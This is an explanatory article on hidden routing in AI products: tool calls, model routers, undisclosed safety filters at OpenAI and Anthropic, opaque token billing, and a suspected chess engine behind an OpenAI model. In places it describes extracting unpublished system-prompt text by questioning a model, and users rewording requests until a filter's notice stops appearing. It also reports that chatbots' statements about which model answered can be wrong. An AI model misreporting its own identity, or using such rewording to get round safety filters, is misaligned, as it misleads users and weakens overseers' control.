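# Hidden routing in AI products: telling a model's own ability from the software around it

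## What is an AI product made of besides the model?

Hidden routing is when an AI product passes a customer's request to a component the customer doesn't know about, such as a second model, a search engine, a calculator, a game engine or a person. It matters because people judge AI by what products do. When a chatbot correctly answers a long multiplication, a user will usually conclude that the AI can multiply, although one line of ordinary code may have done the work. Suspicions of hidden routing include the claim that an OpenAI model secretly consulted a chess engine and complaints that ChatGPT switches between models. In some products sold as AI, people did the work by hand.

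A model is a trained neural network that turns input text into output text using only its stored weights. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and stay fixed until the company trains the model again. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model produces its answer one token at a time. A learned ability is a skill that comes from the weights alone, with no outside software at the time of use. A product is everything the customer uses under one name, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Products and models are easy to confuse because Claude and Gemini are each the name of both an app and a family of models.

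Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) made much the same distinction in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*. They defined a model as "simply a statistical model" and a compound AI system as one that tackles a task with several interacting components. One of their examples was ChatGPT Plus, which then combined a language model with a web browser, a Python interpreter and an image generator.

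Some of what surrounds the model is text, such as the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before the conversation, normally out of the user's sight. Anthropic uses one in its apps to supply current information and encourage certain behaviour, and it publishes part of the wording. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published text for current models is one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that Anthropic does not publish there. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found some of the unpublished text by questioning the model. The published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations, but the model gave detailed rules for using it and attributed them to a separate block that follows the core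 prompt.

Other parts are software. A router decides which model or subsystem handles a request, usually to save money. Zaharia and colleagues cite FrugalGPT, a research system that learned to send each request to a suitable model and matched the best single service at up to 90% less cost. A safety filter checks text on its way in or out and can block it. Developers add filters because training can hardly guarantee that a model will avoid a given behaviour, as Zaharia and colleagues point out. The interface, the window with its buttons and labels, determines how much of the other parts a user sees.

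Of the product's parts, the tool call causes the most confusion. It is a model's request for outside software to do a step and return the result. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, describes the exchange in five steps. The developer's program sends the model a question and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, such as a request to run a weather tool with the argument "Paris". The program runs the tool. It then sends the result back to the model in a second request. The model writes its final answer or requests another tool.

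Anthropic states in *How tool use works* that the model "never runs anything on its own." Some tools run on the developer's machines, while others, such as web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's. When the developer supplies the tool, the model receives only the tool's description and results. A tool named "get_weather" could get its data from a satellite feed or from a person observing the weather, and the model's input would be the same.

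### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a user types "What is 48,271 × 9,306, and will it rain in Oslo tomorrow?" The interface sends the question to the company's servers, where software joins it to the system prompt, the tool descriptions and any earlier messages. A router, if the product has one, picks a model around this point, and an input filter may check the text. The model then receives the combined text as one long input, and the user's question may be the smallest part of it.

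The product can do the multiplication in two ways. The model can produce the digits from its weights, either at once or after writing out the partial products. Both count as learned ability, since no outside software takes part. Or the model can write a call to a code tool to evaluate `48271 * 9306`, and the software runs the code and returns 449,209,926.

How far to trust the weights alone depends on the model. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 multiplications to five small models, without tools. The best model got 60.8% right, on problems no larger than three digits by four. Another, Qwen3.5-2B, got 26.5% right on three digits by three, but its wrong answers across the whole set were off by an average of 1.1%, so a reader would not spot them at a glance. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models are much larger and often hand big calculations to tools.

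The leading models of 2025 still had this weakness despite their size. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026) asked such models to add pairs of numbers up to a hundred digits long, which is easier than multiplying them. Accuracy dropped well below 100% for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with a code tool switched on. Part of the problem is how numbers are split into tokens. The software that prepares text for GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so 48271, typed without a comma, reaches the model as 482 and 71. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

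The Gemini version with the code tool usually wrote a short Python program. It still made mistakes, which Bie and colleagues traced to cases where the model skipped the tool or copied its result wrongly. So a product with a calculator may still answer from the model's weights alone, and a wrong answer does not prove that the calculator was not used.

A model can't forecast tomorrow's rain in Oslo from its weights alone, because they stopped changing months ago. Anthropic gives "today's weather" as an example of data that needs a tool. Without a tool, the model can describe Oslo's usual climate, state that it has no forecast, or make one up. With a tool, it usually searches the web. ChatGPT can start a search without the user asking for it, and according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, it typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries for outside search companies.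 For this question, a query might be "Oslo weather forecast tomorrow".

Search might even do the sum. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, a help page for the business and school versions, lists both calculations and weather among the special results that ChatGPT can return with data from Microsoft's Bing or other providers. If so, an outside provider could have supplied both halves of the answer.

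The user would probably see much of this process for the weather question. ChatGPT's searched answers may include citations and a "Sources" button, and Anthropic's *Enabling and using web search* says that Claude shows an indicator while it searches and then cites its sources. It is less clear what the user would see for the multiplication. ChatGPT can run code to analyse data, and OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* says that users can review code-backed analysis. But if the interface displays no code, a user cannot tell from one correct nine-digit answer whether the model or a Python interpreter did the multiplication.

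Developers who use a model through its API, the interface through which programs send it requests, get a fuller record. When Anthropic's own servers run a tool, the response lists the tool calls and their results. Someone using a travel app built on Claude sees only as much of that record as the app's developer chooses to display.

AI companies now list many tools that their products can use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT capabilities overview* includes web search, code for data analysis, image generation, voice, memory and "deep research", which reads many online sources and writes a structured report. Anthropic runs web search, page retrieval and code execution for developers who switch them on. Google lets Gemini, with the user's permission, summarise Gmail messages, create calendar events, play music from Spotify and send WhatsApp messages. In August 2026, *Now you can connect even more of your favorite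 apps and services* (Lowe, 2026) announced more connections for Gemini, including Ticketmaster and, in Britain, the restaurant-booking service OpenTable.

Researchers published proposals for such combinations before ChatGPT existed. In *MRKL Systems* (May 2022), Karpas, Abend and colleagues at the Israeli company AI21 Labs argued that language models have inherent limits and that builders should join them to separate modules for knowledge and reasoning. They also described their own working version, Jurassic-X. In *Toolformer* (2023), Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues trained the model itself to choose when to call a tool, which one, and with what input. Their tools included a calculator, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar. They explained that large models struggle with arithmetic and factual lookup, where much simpler systems excel.

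### Mixture of experts

Many current models use a design called "mixture of experts", which also has a component called a router. Its experts are much less like a team of specialists, such as a mathematician and a chess master, than the name suggests.

A language model consists of layers, and a standard layer contains a feed-forward network, a block of weights through which every token passes. In a mixture-of-experts layer, designers replace that single block with several smaller ones, the "experts". As *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) sets out the common method, a small routing component scores every expert for each token, and only the top few do any work. *What Gets Activated* (2026) gives two to six as typical. If x is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point, the weights on the experts are

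G(x) = softmax(W · x),

where W is a table of trained weights and softmax turns raw scores into positive fractions that add up to one. The layer's output is the sum of Gᵢ(x) · eᵢ(x) over the chosen experts, eᵢ(x) being the output of expert i. With two experts chosen, at 0.6 and 0.3, the layer adds 0.6 times the first expert's numbers to 0.3 times the second's and hands the total to the next layer. All tokens still go through the same attention mechanism, the part of the layer that relates each token to the others, as *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) explains.

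The model repeats this choice at every such layer and, in the common design, for every token. A model with forty of these layers would make four thousand selections to write a hundred tokens. No single expert processes the whole question or produces an answer to it. The experts and the component that selects them are all weights in one network, and anyone who downloads the model gets all of them.

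Experts specialise to some extent. The survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they tend to divide by topic or discourse structure when the model routes a whole input at once, and more finely when it routes token by token. But even an expert that responded mainly to digits would be part of the model, and its arithmetic would be a learned ability. Below, "router" means software outside the model.

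### How much the company tells

Companies vary widely in how much they disclose about the parts of their products. The clearest disclosures appear in the interface while a part is in use, as Claude's search indicator does.

Many other parts of an AI product are described only in documentation. In November 2024 Willison typed "weather" into ChatGPT and got a forecast for Half Moon Bay, California, a place the prompt had not mentioned. OpenAI explained on its help page that ChatGPT estimates a general location from the user's internet address and may share it with search providers. More recently, Anthropic described in *Web search tool*, a page for developers, how Claude can use newer versions of the tool to write and run a program that filters search results before they enter the model's input.

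Some parts of an AI product come to light only when someone asks the product about them. Anthropic's published prompts leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools, so in April 2026 Willison asked Claude for an exact copy of them and received a list. Such a reply is useful but not strong evidence, because the model generates it and can make things up. The reply can also cover only what is in the model's input or weights. Tool descriptions are in the input, so the model can repeat them. A router that acts before the model starts, or a filter that acts after it finishes, may leave no trace in either place, so a chatbot's denial is very weak evidence that the product has no such part.

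In the most extreme cases, the company denies that a part exists or tries to keep outsiders from finding it. People who suspected a hidden chess engine were accusing a company of this kind of concealment.

Routing is hidden, or secret, when neither the interface nor the accessible documentation discloses it. This includes routing that a user could discover by asking, because few users will think to ask. Routing described on a public help page doesn't count, however few people read the page, because the company has published the fact and outsiders can check whether the page exists. The company could still do much more to make the routing known, since a sentence deep in a developer's manual informs hardly anybody.

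A company can have ordinary reasons for hiding the steps behind a final output, and doing so is not in itself deception. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) give three such reasons in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, a position paper on commercial services that return only the final output. The intermediate output is long, messy and sometimes wrong. Showing it would reveal to competitors how the system works and help attackers get round its safeguards. Hiding it also lets the company replace a model or a tool without changing what customers see.

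That last freedom is the worrying one because, as Sun and colleagues point out, a provider can bill for one model or tool, run a cheaper one and keep the difference, and the customer has no direct way to notice. They argue from incentives and do not show that any company has done this.

Whether a company misleads customers by not mentioning the software around its model depends on what it has claimed, or has profited from letting them believe. A user who asks a chatbot about rain in Oslo isn't wronged if the forecast came from a weather service, because the user wanted a forecast and got one. But if the company advertised that its model multiplies five-digit numbers unaided, and a Python interpreter did the multiplication, the advertisement would be false.

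## Do AI companies switch models without telling users?

Some AI companies have switched models without telling users. In September 2025, OpenAI was sending some ChatGPT messages to a model the user had not chosen, with no notice on the reply. In February 2026, a user found the same thing happening in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. In both cases OpenAI had published some information about the switching beforehand, but too little for most users to recognise it when it happened. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would weaken some of Claude's answers without marking them, then dropped the secrecy a day later after an outcry. Claude's apps now show which model wrote the reply whenever a safety filter causes a switch.

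### The GPT-5 router

GPT-5 was several models when OpenAI launched it on 7 August 2025, though many users took it for one, as Goldman reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI listed the models the same day in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In ChatGPT, a router chose between gpt-5-main, a fast model for most questions, and gpt-5-thinking, a slower model for harder problems that reasons at length before it answers. Each had a "mini" version that took over once the user reached a usage limit. ChatGPT also offered gpt-5-thinking-pro, which was the thinking model with extra parallel computation, and developers could use a still smaller "nano" model through the API.

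The router chose a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the request needed a tool, and any explicit instruction such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on signals from real use, including when people switched models manually, which responses they preferred, and how often the answers were correct. The same question could therefore go to a different model in October than in August, even though the product's name had not changed.

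The choice of model made a large difference to some answers. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking got 55% right on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 46% for gpt-5-main and 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The mini model gave fewer wrong answers than gpt-5-thinking, 26% against 40%, because it declined to answer far more often. ChatGPT normally has web search switched on, which probably narrows these gaps. Even so, a user who reached the limit had a noticeably weaker system afterwards.

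OpenAI described the router in both its launch post and the system card, so this was not hidden routing. Goldman found that users objected mainly to losing control. They had lost the older models they were used to, some of which had served them as therapists or friends, and software now chose the model instead of letting them pick from a menu. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called that menu a "very confusing mess". Some users suspected deliberate deception. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o, the main earlier model, for Pro users, raised the usage limits and said it had fixed faults in the routing.

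Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told Goldman he believed the answers were inconsistent because the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models and joined the results, but he could not confirm it. OpenAI says the router picks a model and doesn't mention splitting a query, so this explanation remains a guess. William Falcon of Lightning AI pointed out that outsiders also can't rule out a router inside the earlier GPT-4 product.

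Besides saving money, routing can speed up answers to easy questions. It also lets a company keep using older models it has already paid to train, according to You. Robert Nishihara of Anyscale, another AI company, noted that a company can upgrade one part of such a system without retraining the rest.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it said it planned to merge the system's abilities into a single model, but the next version still had a router. Willison, in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, highlighted OpenAI's confirmation that GPT-5.1 Auto would continue to send each query to the most suitable model. One of those models, GPT-5.1 Instant, could also decide whether to reason before replying. This isn't routing, because the same weights produce both the quick and the slow answers, but a user who sees only a longer pause can't tell whether Auto chose a different model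 or Instant reasoned first. Auto was not available through the API, so researchers who tested GPT-5.1 there were testing only part of the system that ChatGPT users had.

### The safety router

The next dispute was about messages that users had addressed to a particular model. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI wrote that it would soon route "some sensitive conversations" to a reasoning model such as gpt-5-thinking, "regardless of which model a person first selected". It gave signs of acute distress as an example. OpenAI said it was doing this because reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests. The post gave no start date and did not explain how users would know that a switch had happened.

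Users noticed the switching on 27 September. The next day, a user called Lex published *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025), which examined 48 logged exchanges with ChatGPT. Lex had been using GPT-5's automatic mode. In some exchanges, the technical data recorded with the reply showed that an "auto-switcher" was on and listed the answering model as "gpt-5-chat-safety", a name absent from OpenAI's documentation. The technology news site The Decoder reported that other users had similar results and had also found a model called "gpt-5-a-t-mini", which seemed to answer prompts that might be asking for something illegal.

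Much of the anger came from people who had selected GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, referred to "the strong reactions to 4o responses" in a statement on 28 September (reproduced in Willison, 2025) and confirmed that OpenAI had started testing a safety router. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the router might temporarily switch individual messages to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such subjects. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

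By mid-October OpenAI had added a note, "Used GPT-5", under some of the replies written by a model other than the one selected. A participant quoted the company's explanation of the note in a forum discussion started by Diana (2025), *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*. The note was easy to miss. One user in that discussion wrote that the mobile app showed nothing and that the desktop version had a tiny icon that showed the model's name on hover. In another post, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user complained that the menu still displayed GPT-4o after GPT-5 had answered.

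OpenAI's explanation of the note also contradicted part of Turley's. OpenAI warned that a reply's statement about which model wrote it is generated text and can be wrong, and that users should rely on the note instead. Before the note appeared, such statements were the only way OpenAI had offered to identify a switched reply.

OpenAI had therefore announced that it would override some users' choice of model, and users had observed it doing so. They had to infer what triggered the router and why OpenAI wanted it. Lex argued that almost any warmth towards the chatbot, which Lex called Nexus, was enough. The best evidence was two requests for the same thing. "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with GPT-5, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. This fits Turley's phrase about emotional topics, but it is one pair from one person's chats, and Lex doesn't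 show that the two messages followed the same conversation. If the router takes earlier messages into account, it might have reacted to one of those instead. Sending both versions many times from an identical starting point would have settled whether the wording caused the switch.

Lex also accused OpenAI of contradicting itself, saying it had announced routing only for acute distress. That overstates it a little, because the September post spoke of sensitive conversations and gave distress as one example. Still, nobody reading the post would have expected a cheerful request for a summary to trigger a safety system. OpenAI announced the routing of distressed users before it began but, if Lex is right about the trigger, did not disclose the routing of merely friendly ones until Turley's statement.

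The evidence for a financial motive is weaker. One user in Diana's discussion claimed to have screenshots of switched messages with nothing sensitive in them. Another, citing the prices OpenAI charged developers, argued that safety was an excuse because GPT-5 was cheaper to run than GPT-4o. A third participant answered that GPT-5 cost exactly as much as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that competition influenced the price. OpenAI had also said it switched messages to a reasoning model, which would be an unlikely way to save money because reasoning models write much more text for each answer. The cost of running gpt-5-chat-safety is unknown.

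Changes in style are even weaker evidence of a model switch. Diana reported that GPT-4o's fiction had become flat since about 9 October, and lowered its score from 14 out of 14 to 4 on a home-made scale. A model switch could cause that, but so could a new system prompt or an update released under the same model name. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to change how it responded to people in distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The dispute over GPT-4o ended when OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

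### Codex in February 2026

A day earlier, a Codex subscriber had noticed that the product had suddenly become slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and posted the result on the programmers' forum Hacker News as *Ask HN* (2026). The subscriber had been working with GPT-5.3-Codex, but the log of the server's response listed the model as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". This is much better evidence than a change of tone because the name came from OpenAI's own system.

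OpenAI had documented the practice in general terms in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, which describes software that monitors conversations for dangerous cybersecurity work and sends some high-risk traffic to less capable models. OpenAI also acknowledged that the monitor would flag innocent users. On a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the monitor's second stage caught 77.8% of the prompts it should have flagged, but only 37.1% of its flags were correct. OpenAI had deliberately tuned the system to prefer false alarms to missed attacks. The Hacker News user later reported a second switch, even after verifying their identity with OpenAI as a legitimate security user.

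A careful reader of the system card could have known that Codex sometimes switched models, but a programmer in the middle of a job had to find out from a log. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's summary of OpenAI's documentation, reports that by April Codex displayed a notice when it rerouted a request. The response data also included the name of the model that answered.

### Anthropic's invisible safeguard

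Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with several safety filters, most of them visible to users. If a filter detected a request about hacking techniques, for example, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead and the user would see a notice. But Anthropic wrote in the 319-page system card that the filter for people building large language models would "not be visible to the user". *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage.

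Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less well. Anthropic listed three ways to do this. It could modify the prompt the model receives. It could use steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to the model's internal values to push its output in some direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights to change how a large model behaves. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

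*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described this as a silent switch to a less capable model, but the original system card ruled that out: "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." With the first two methods, customers would have got the weights they paid for, but with reduced performance. The third is harder to classify, since a model with altered weights is arguably a different model under the same name. All three would have affected customers in much the same way.

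*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) noted that the critics included people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hobbling everyone else who tried to do the same. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, others feared that academic researchers would no longer be able to measure the model properly. An invisible safeguard could lower its score on a machine-learning test, and nothing in the results would show why.

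Anthropic backed down the next evening. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes its explanation, which contains the best case for secrecy that either company has made. Users can reword a request until a visible filter's notice stops appearing, so the filter has to be robust, and that takes time to get right. An invisible filter gives attackers no such feedback, so Anthropic could aim it narrowly, release the model sooner and catch few innocent people. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

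When Anthropic announced the change, it warned Goldman that users might see more false alarms while it refined the filters. The visible filters were already making mistakes. Understanding AI found that, on the day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" made Fable 5 hand over to the weaker model. But a user who sees a false alarm can rephrase the question or try another product, while one who unknowingly gets a deliberately poor answer may spend a week building on it. For a company that sells help with difficult technical work, that seems a worse failure than a mistaken refusal, even if it is rarer.

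Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped concealing it. In its revised *System Card* (2026), the company said it worried about speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. A spokesperson gave Quiroz-Gutierrez two further reasons. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models, and the company did not want to help foreign adversaries catch up with the United States in chips. The ban on building competing models also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, which is partly why the critics were suspicious.

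### What happens now when a safety filter fires

When Anthropic's filters flag a request, the company now usually passes it to a weaker model and tells the user. Under OpenAI's published rules for cybersecurity and biology, a flagged request can lead to a delay, a block or a loss of access. The table gives the companies' stated rules, from Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, and OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* and *Cybersecurity checks*.

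| Product | Subjects that trigger the filter | What happens | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude apps, Fable 5 and 5.1 | Offensive cybersecurity, much of biology, some work on building large models | An Opus model answers: Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology | A notice, and a label naming the model |
| Claude apps, Opus 5.5 | The same subjects, with differences in detail | Opus 4.8 answers on cybersecurity, Opus 5 on the rest | The same |
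| Claude apps, Opus 5 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | The same |
| Claude API | As for the model in use | The request stops, unless the developer has set up a fallback | A stop reason |
| ChatGPT and Codex | Some cybersecurity and biology | An extra check, then the reply or a block | A notice, a delay or missing content |
| OpenAI API | Suspicious cybersecurity activity | An error, or temporary loss of access | An error code |

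Claude's filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so an innocent question about a document can trigger a switch to a weaker model because of something in the document. The app then stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Developers who set up a fallback through the API get a reply that is "annotated so you can tell what happened", according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*.

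The filters were broad partly because that allowed an earlier release. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that a very broad biology filter had let it release the model weeks or months earlier than a precise one would have. It then narrowed the filter by writing out the harmless uses in detail.

OpenAI's rules have been less stable. When GPT-5.6 was new, OpenAI offered users whose request was under a safety check the option of retrying it with Luna, a faster and weaker version of the model, and said that Codex would "not silently switch models through this control". OpenAI later removed both the option and the assurance from its help page. Customers can no longer hold the company to that assurance, but it covered only the retry option, and its removal is not evidence that silent switching has resumed.

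Some users still suspect hidden switching, and some of these suspicions are hard to check. In *GPT-5.6 Luna appears in my usage statistics*, a user on OpenAI's forum reported that their usage record included a model they had never selected. A hidden switch could explain this, but so could a background task or a record-keeping error.

Usage limits also still cause switches, although less than they used to. OpenAI announced in its 2026 release notes that voice conversations on the Plus and Pro plans would no longer move to a mini model when the subscriber reached the limit.

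### Consent, repeatable results and price

A label tells users about a switch but doesn't give them a choice, which many of ChatGPT's paying customers wanted. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who called the model menu "basically UI theater". At the time, users couldn't turn off the safety router. Claude's setting lets users refuse the substitute, but they can't make the original model answer. If the danger is real, this limit is necessary, because a hacking filter would be useless if any hacker could switch it off. The argument is weaker when the user has only thanked a chatbot too warmly.

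Switching also makes results harder to repeat, because a researcher who runs the same test twice needs to know that the same model answered both times. Anthropic discloses that Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because Opus 4.8 answers when the filter fires. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 without those safeguards, scores far higher. Testing only Fable 5 would therefore accurately measure the product's hacking ability but greatly understate that of the underlying model.

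The financial objection to switching models depends on how the company charges. A ChatGPT subscriber may feel cheated of the model they chose, but they pay a monthly fee for access to several models, with no separate price for each message. An API customer pays by the token for a named model, and would overpay if a cheaper one answered at the same rate. When a fallback model answers, Anthropic avoids this by charging that model's rate.

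### Paying for work the customer cannot see

Even when the right model answers, customers may be unable to see much of what they pay for. A reasoning model reasons at length before it answers, and the provider charges for those tokens but usually returns only the answer, sometimes with a summary. In 2025, Sun and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 produced about 25 tokens of hidden reasoning for each token of answer, and o3-mini about 46. At o3's price then, $40 per million tokens, a 1,000-token answer would have cost about $1.05, including four cents for the text the customer could read.

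Agents add further layers because a model plans a task and carries it out in many steps, often by calling tools or other models. These steps all use tokens, as do the instructions and summaries the models send each other. Some companies charge for this use in credits. Manus, for example, sold 1,900 credits for $19 a month, enough for two or three complex tasks. Sun and colleagues point out that users can rarely work out what a single task cost.

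Besides substituting cheaper models or tools, a dishonest provider could exaggerate the amount of work. Sun and colleagues put both into one formula. In slightly simplified notation, the extra profit is

P = (T̂ · q + Ĉ · c) − (T · q′ + C · c′).

T̂ and Ĉ are the numbers of tokens and tool calls on the bill, and T and C are the true numbers. A token is worth q from the promised model and q′ from the model the provider actually used; c and c′ are the corresponding values for tool calls. An honest provider has P = 0, leaving aside its normal margin. Suppose a provider generates 10,000 hidden tokens, bills for 12,000, and uses a model whose tokens are worth half as much as the named model's. With no tool calls, P is 12,000q − 5,000q = 7,000q, which is more than half the bill.

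A provider could inflate the bill without falsifying the token count, by padding the reasoning with repeated steps or adding an instruction such as "think as many steps as you can" to the prompt. The customer would then pay for extra tokens that the model really generated but that served no useful purpose. Publishing the reasoning would not entirely solve this, because someone would have to judge which steps were necessary.

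Customers also can't easily tell how many reasoning tokens a task should take. Sun and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict how many the model DeepSeek-R1 would use on mathematics, coding, medical and general questions. The predictions came within 25% of the true number in only 20% to 29% of cases, depending on the subject. A customer relying on these predictions could not tell that a bill was a fifth too high, though better predictors may exist.

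Sun and colleagues saw a partial remedy in Claude Opus 4, which returned its full reasoning to customers in an encrypted form they could not read. For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic blocks prompts that ask Claude to repeat its reasoning word for word, since a competitor could use the reasoning to train its own model. Anthropic also charges for such a request when the block comes before any output, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It discloses this charge on a public help page.

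## Did an OpenAI model secretly use a chess engine?

OpenAI's language model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct almost certainly did not use a chess engine. Many people suspected that it did in September 2023, when it turned out to play like a good club player while the company's newer chat models could hardly finish a game. But its results depended on things that would not affect an engine's play, such as the sequence of moves that led to the current position, and its errors were typical of a program that continues text. Nobody outside OpenAI has inspected the model's weights or the software around them, so the evidence is limited to how the model behaved and a short statement from OpenAI about a different model.

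### How the suspicion arose

OpenAI released the model on 18 September 2023. It was a completion model, which continues any text it receives, unlike the chat models behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained further to answer in conversation. The same day, Slatton (2023) reported on Twitter that the model could "play chess around 1800 Elo".

Elo is the standard rating system in chess. The gap between two ratings predicts how the players will do against each other. If R is a player's rating and S the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

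E = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400)).

Equal players have an expected score of 0.5 each, and a player rated 200 points above the opponent has an expected score of about 0.76. A rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it changes more when the result is surprising. It has a clear meaning only within the group of players who produced it. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate* (2026), a study of chess engines written by AI agents, explains that a rating of 1,800 earned against chess programs is not the same as one earned against people in tournaments.

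Slatton had earlier tried to build a chess bot on GPT-4, hoping for about 1,000 Elo. The bot lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead, even with descriptions of the board in the prompt. The new model needed no such descriptions, only the record of the game in PGN (Portable Game Notation), the text format in which chess databases store games. A PGN file has a header with the players' names, their ratings and the result, followed by moves such as `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3`, in which each side advances a pawn and White then brings out a knight. A completion model asked to continue a file like this will normally write a move.

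Its opponent was Stockfish, a free chess engine. An engine is a program that searches possible continuations and chooses the move leading to the best position it can find. At full strength Stockfish is rated above 3,500, far higher than any human, but users can weaken it. The model beat a version rated at about 1,700 and lost respectably to one at about 2,000. Another programmer, quoted in Slatton's thread, had the model play 180 games and found that 99.7% of its 8,000 moves were legal.

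There were good reasons to be suspicious. The model easily outplayed GPT-4, although OpenAI described it as similar in ability to GPT-3-era models, according to *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024). Chess engines are free, and a short program can pass a game to one. A post in the thread also suggested a possible motive, which was that OpenAI might have wanted a good score on a chess test somebody had added to its public collection of model tests six months earlier.

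Hacker News users explained the theory in November 2024, when a blog post revived the subject. In the discussion *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, started by crescit_eundo, one user suggested that OpenAI had given chess special handling because it was a benchmark worth "winning", then left that handling out of later models once the press lost interest. Another thought the model had merely learned to recognise a chess game and pass it to an engine.

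A remark by Boris Power, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, pointed the other way. He had written of a model's chess that "ELO is around 1800", adding that he didn't think anything had come out about it. Slatton took this to be about GPT-4 and came to believe it only after seeing the new model play. If Slatton's reading is right, Power had already described chess at this level as an ability of a different model.

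### How the model played, and how it failed

The most thorough test at the time was *Debunking the Chessboard* (Acher, 2023), which covered nearly 900 games by four OpenAI models. In 439 of them, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played Stockfish, weakened to levels between about 1,300 and 2,000 Elo. On each turn, Acher's program sent the model a PGN header for an imaginary match between the grandmasters Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi, followed by the moves so far. It took the next few characters of output as the model's move.

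The model scored 32% if every illegal output counts as a loss. By the formula above, a player with that score is about 130 points weaker than the opposition, and the model's rating came out at 1,696. Excluding games with an illegal output raised the rating to 1,743. Acher settled on 1,750, give or take 50, which would put a human in about the top 15% of blitz players on the chess site Lichess.

Illegal outputs ended 70 of the 439 games, or 16%, and no club player breaks the rules that often. The games averaged about fifty moves, so these outputs made up only 0.3% of the model's 23,066 moves. A count from Acher's list shows that most of them weren't really attempts at a move.

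| What the model wrote | Games |
|---|---|
| "1-0", or its beginning, "1-" | 53 |
| A pawn promotion that didn't name the new piece | 6 |
| The beginning of a comment | 5 |
| An ordinary move that broke the rules | 6 |

In PGN, "1-0" records a win for White. The model was playing Black in all but one of the games that it ended by writing a full "1-0", so it was in effect resigning. It usually had good reason to resign, since Stockfish analysed 48 of the positions where it did this and found a forced checkmate for White in 19 and a large advantage for White in 25. Only four were unclear. The prompt may have encouraged this, because its header gave the result as 1-0 before the first move.

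A chess engine returns moves and would be unlikely to write comments. In five games, the model wrote an opening curly bracket, which begins a comment in PGN. One of the comments started "(Leko-G", probably a reference to a game by the grandmaster Peter Leko. Another started with the code that chess sites use to record how much time a player has left. The model had presumably learned both from archives of real games.

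The six illegal moves also look like the errors of something that tracks the board imperfectly. Acher analysed eight such moves, apparently these six and two from other games. In three, the model moved a piece that was shielding its own king from check. In another three, a piece jumped over another in its way. An engine generates its moves from the rules, so it shouldn't make either mistake.

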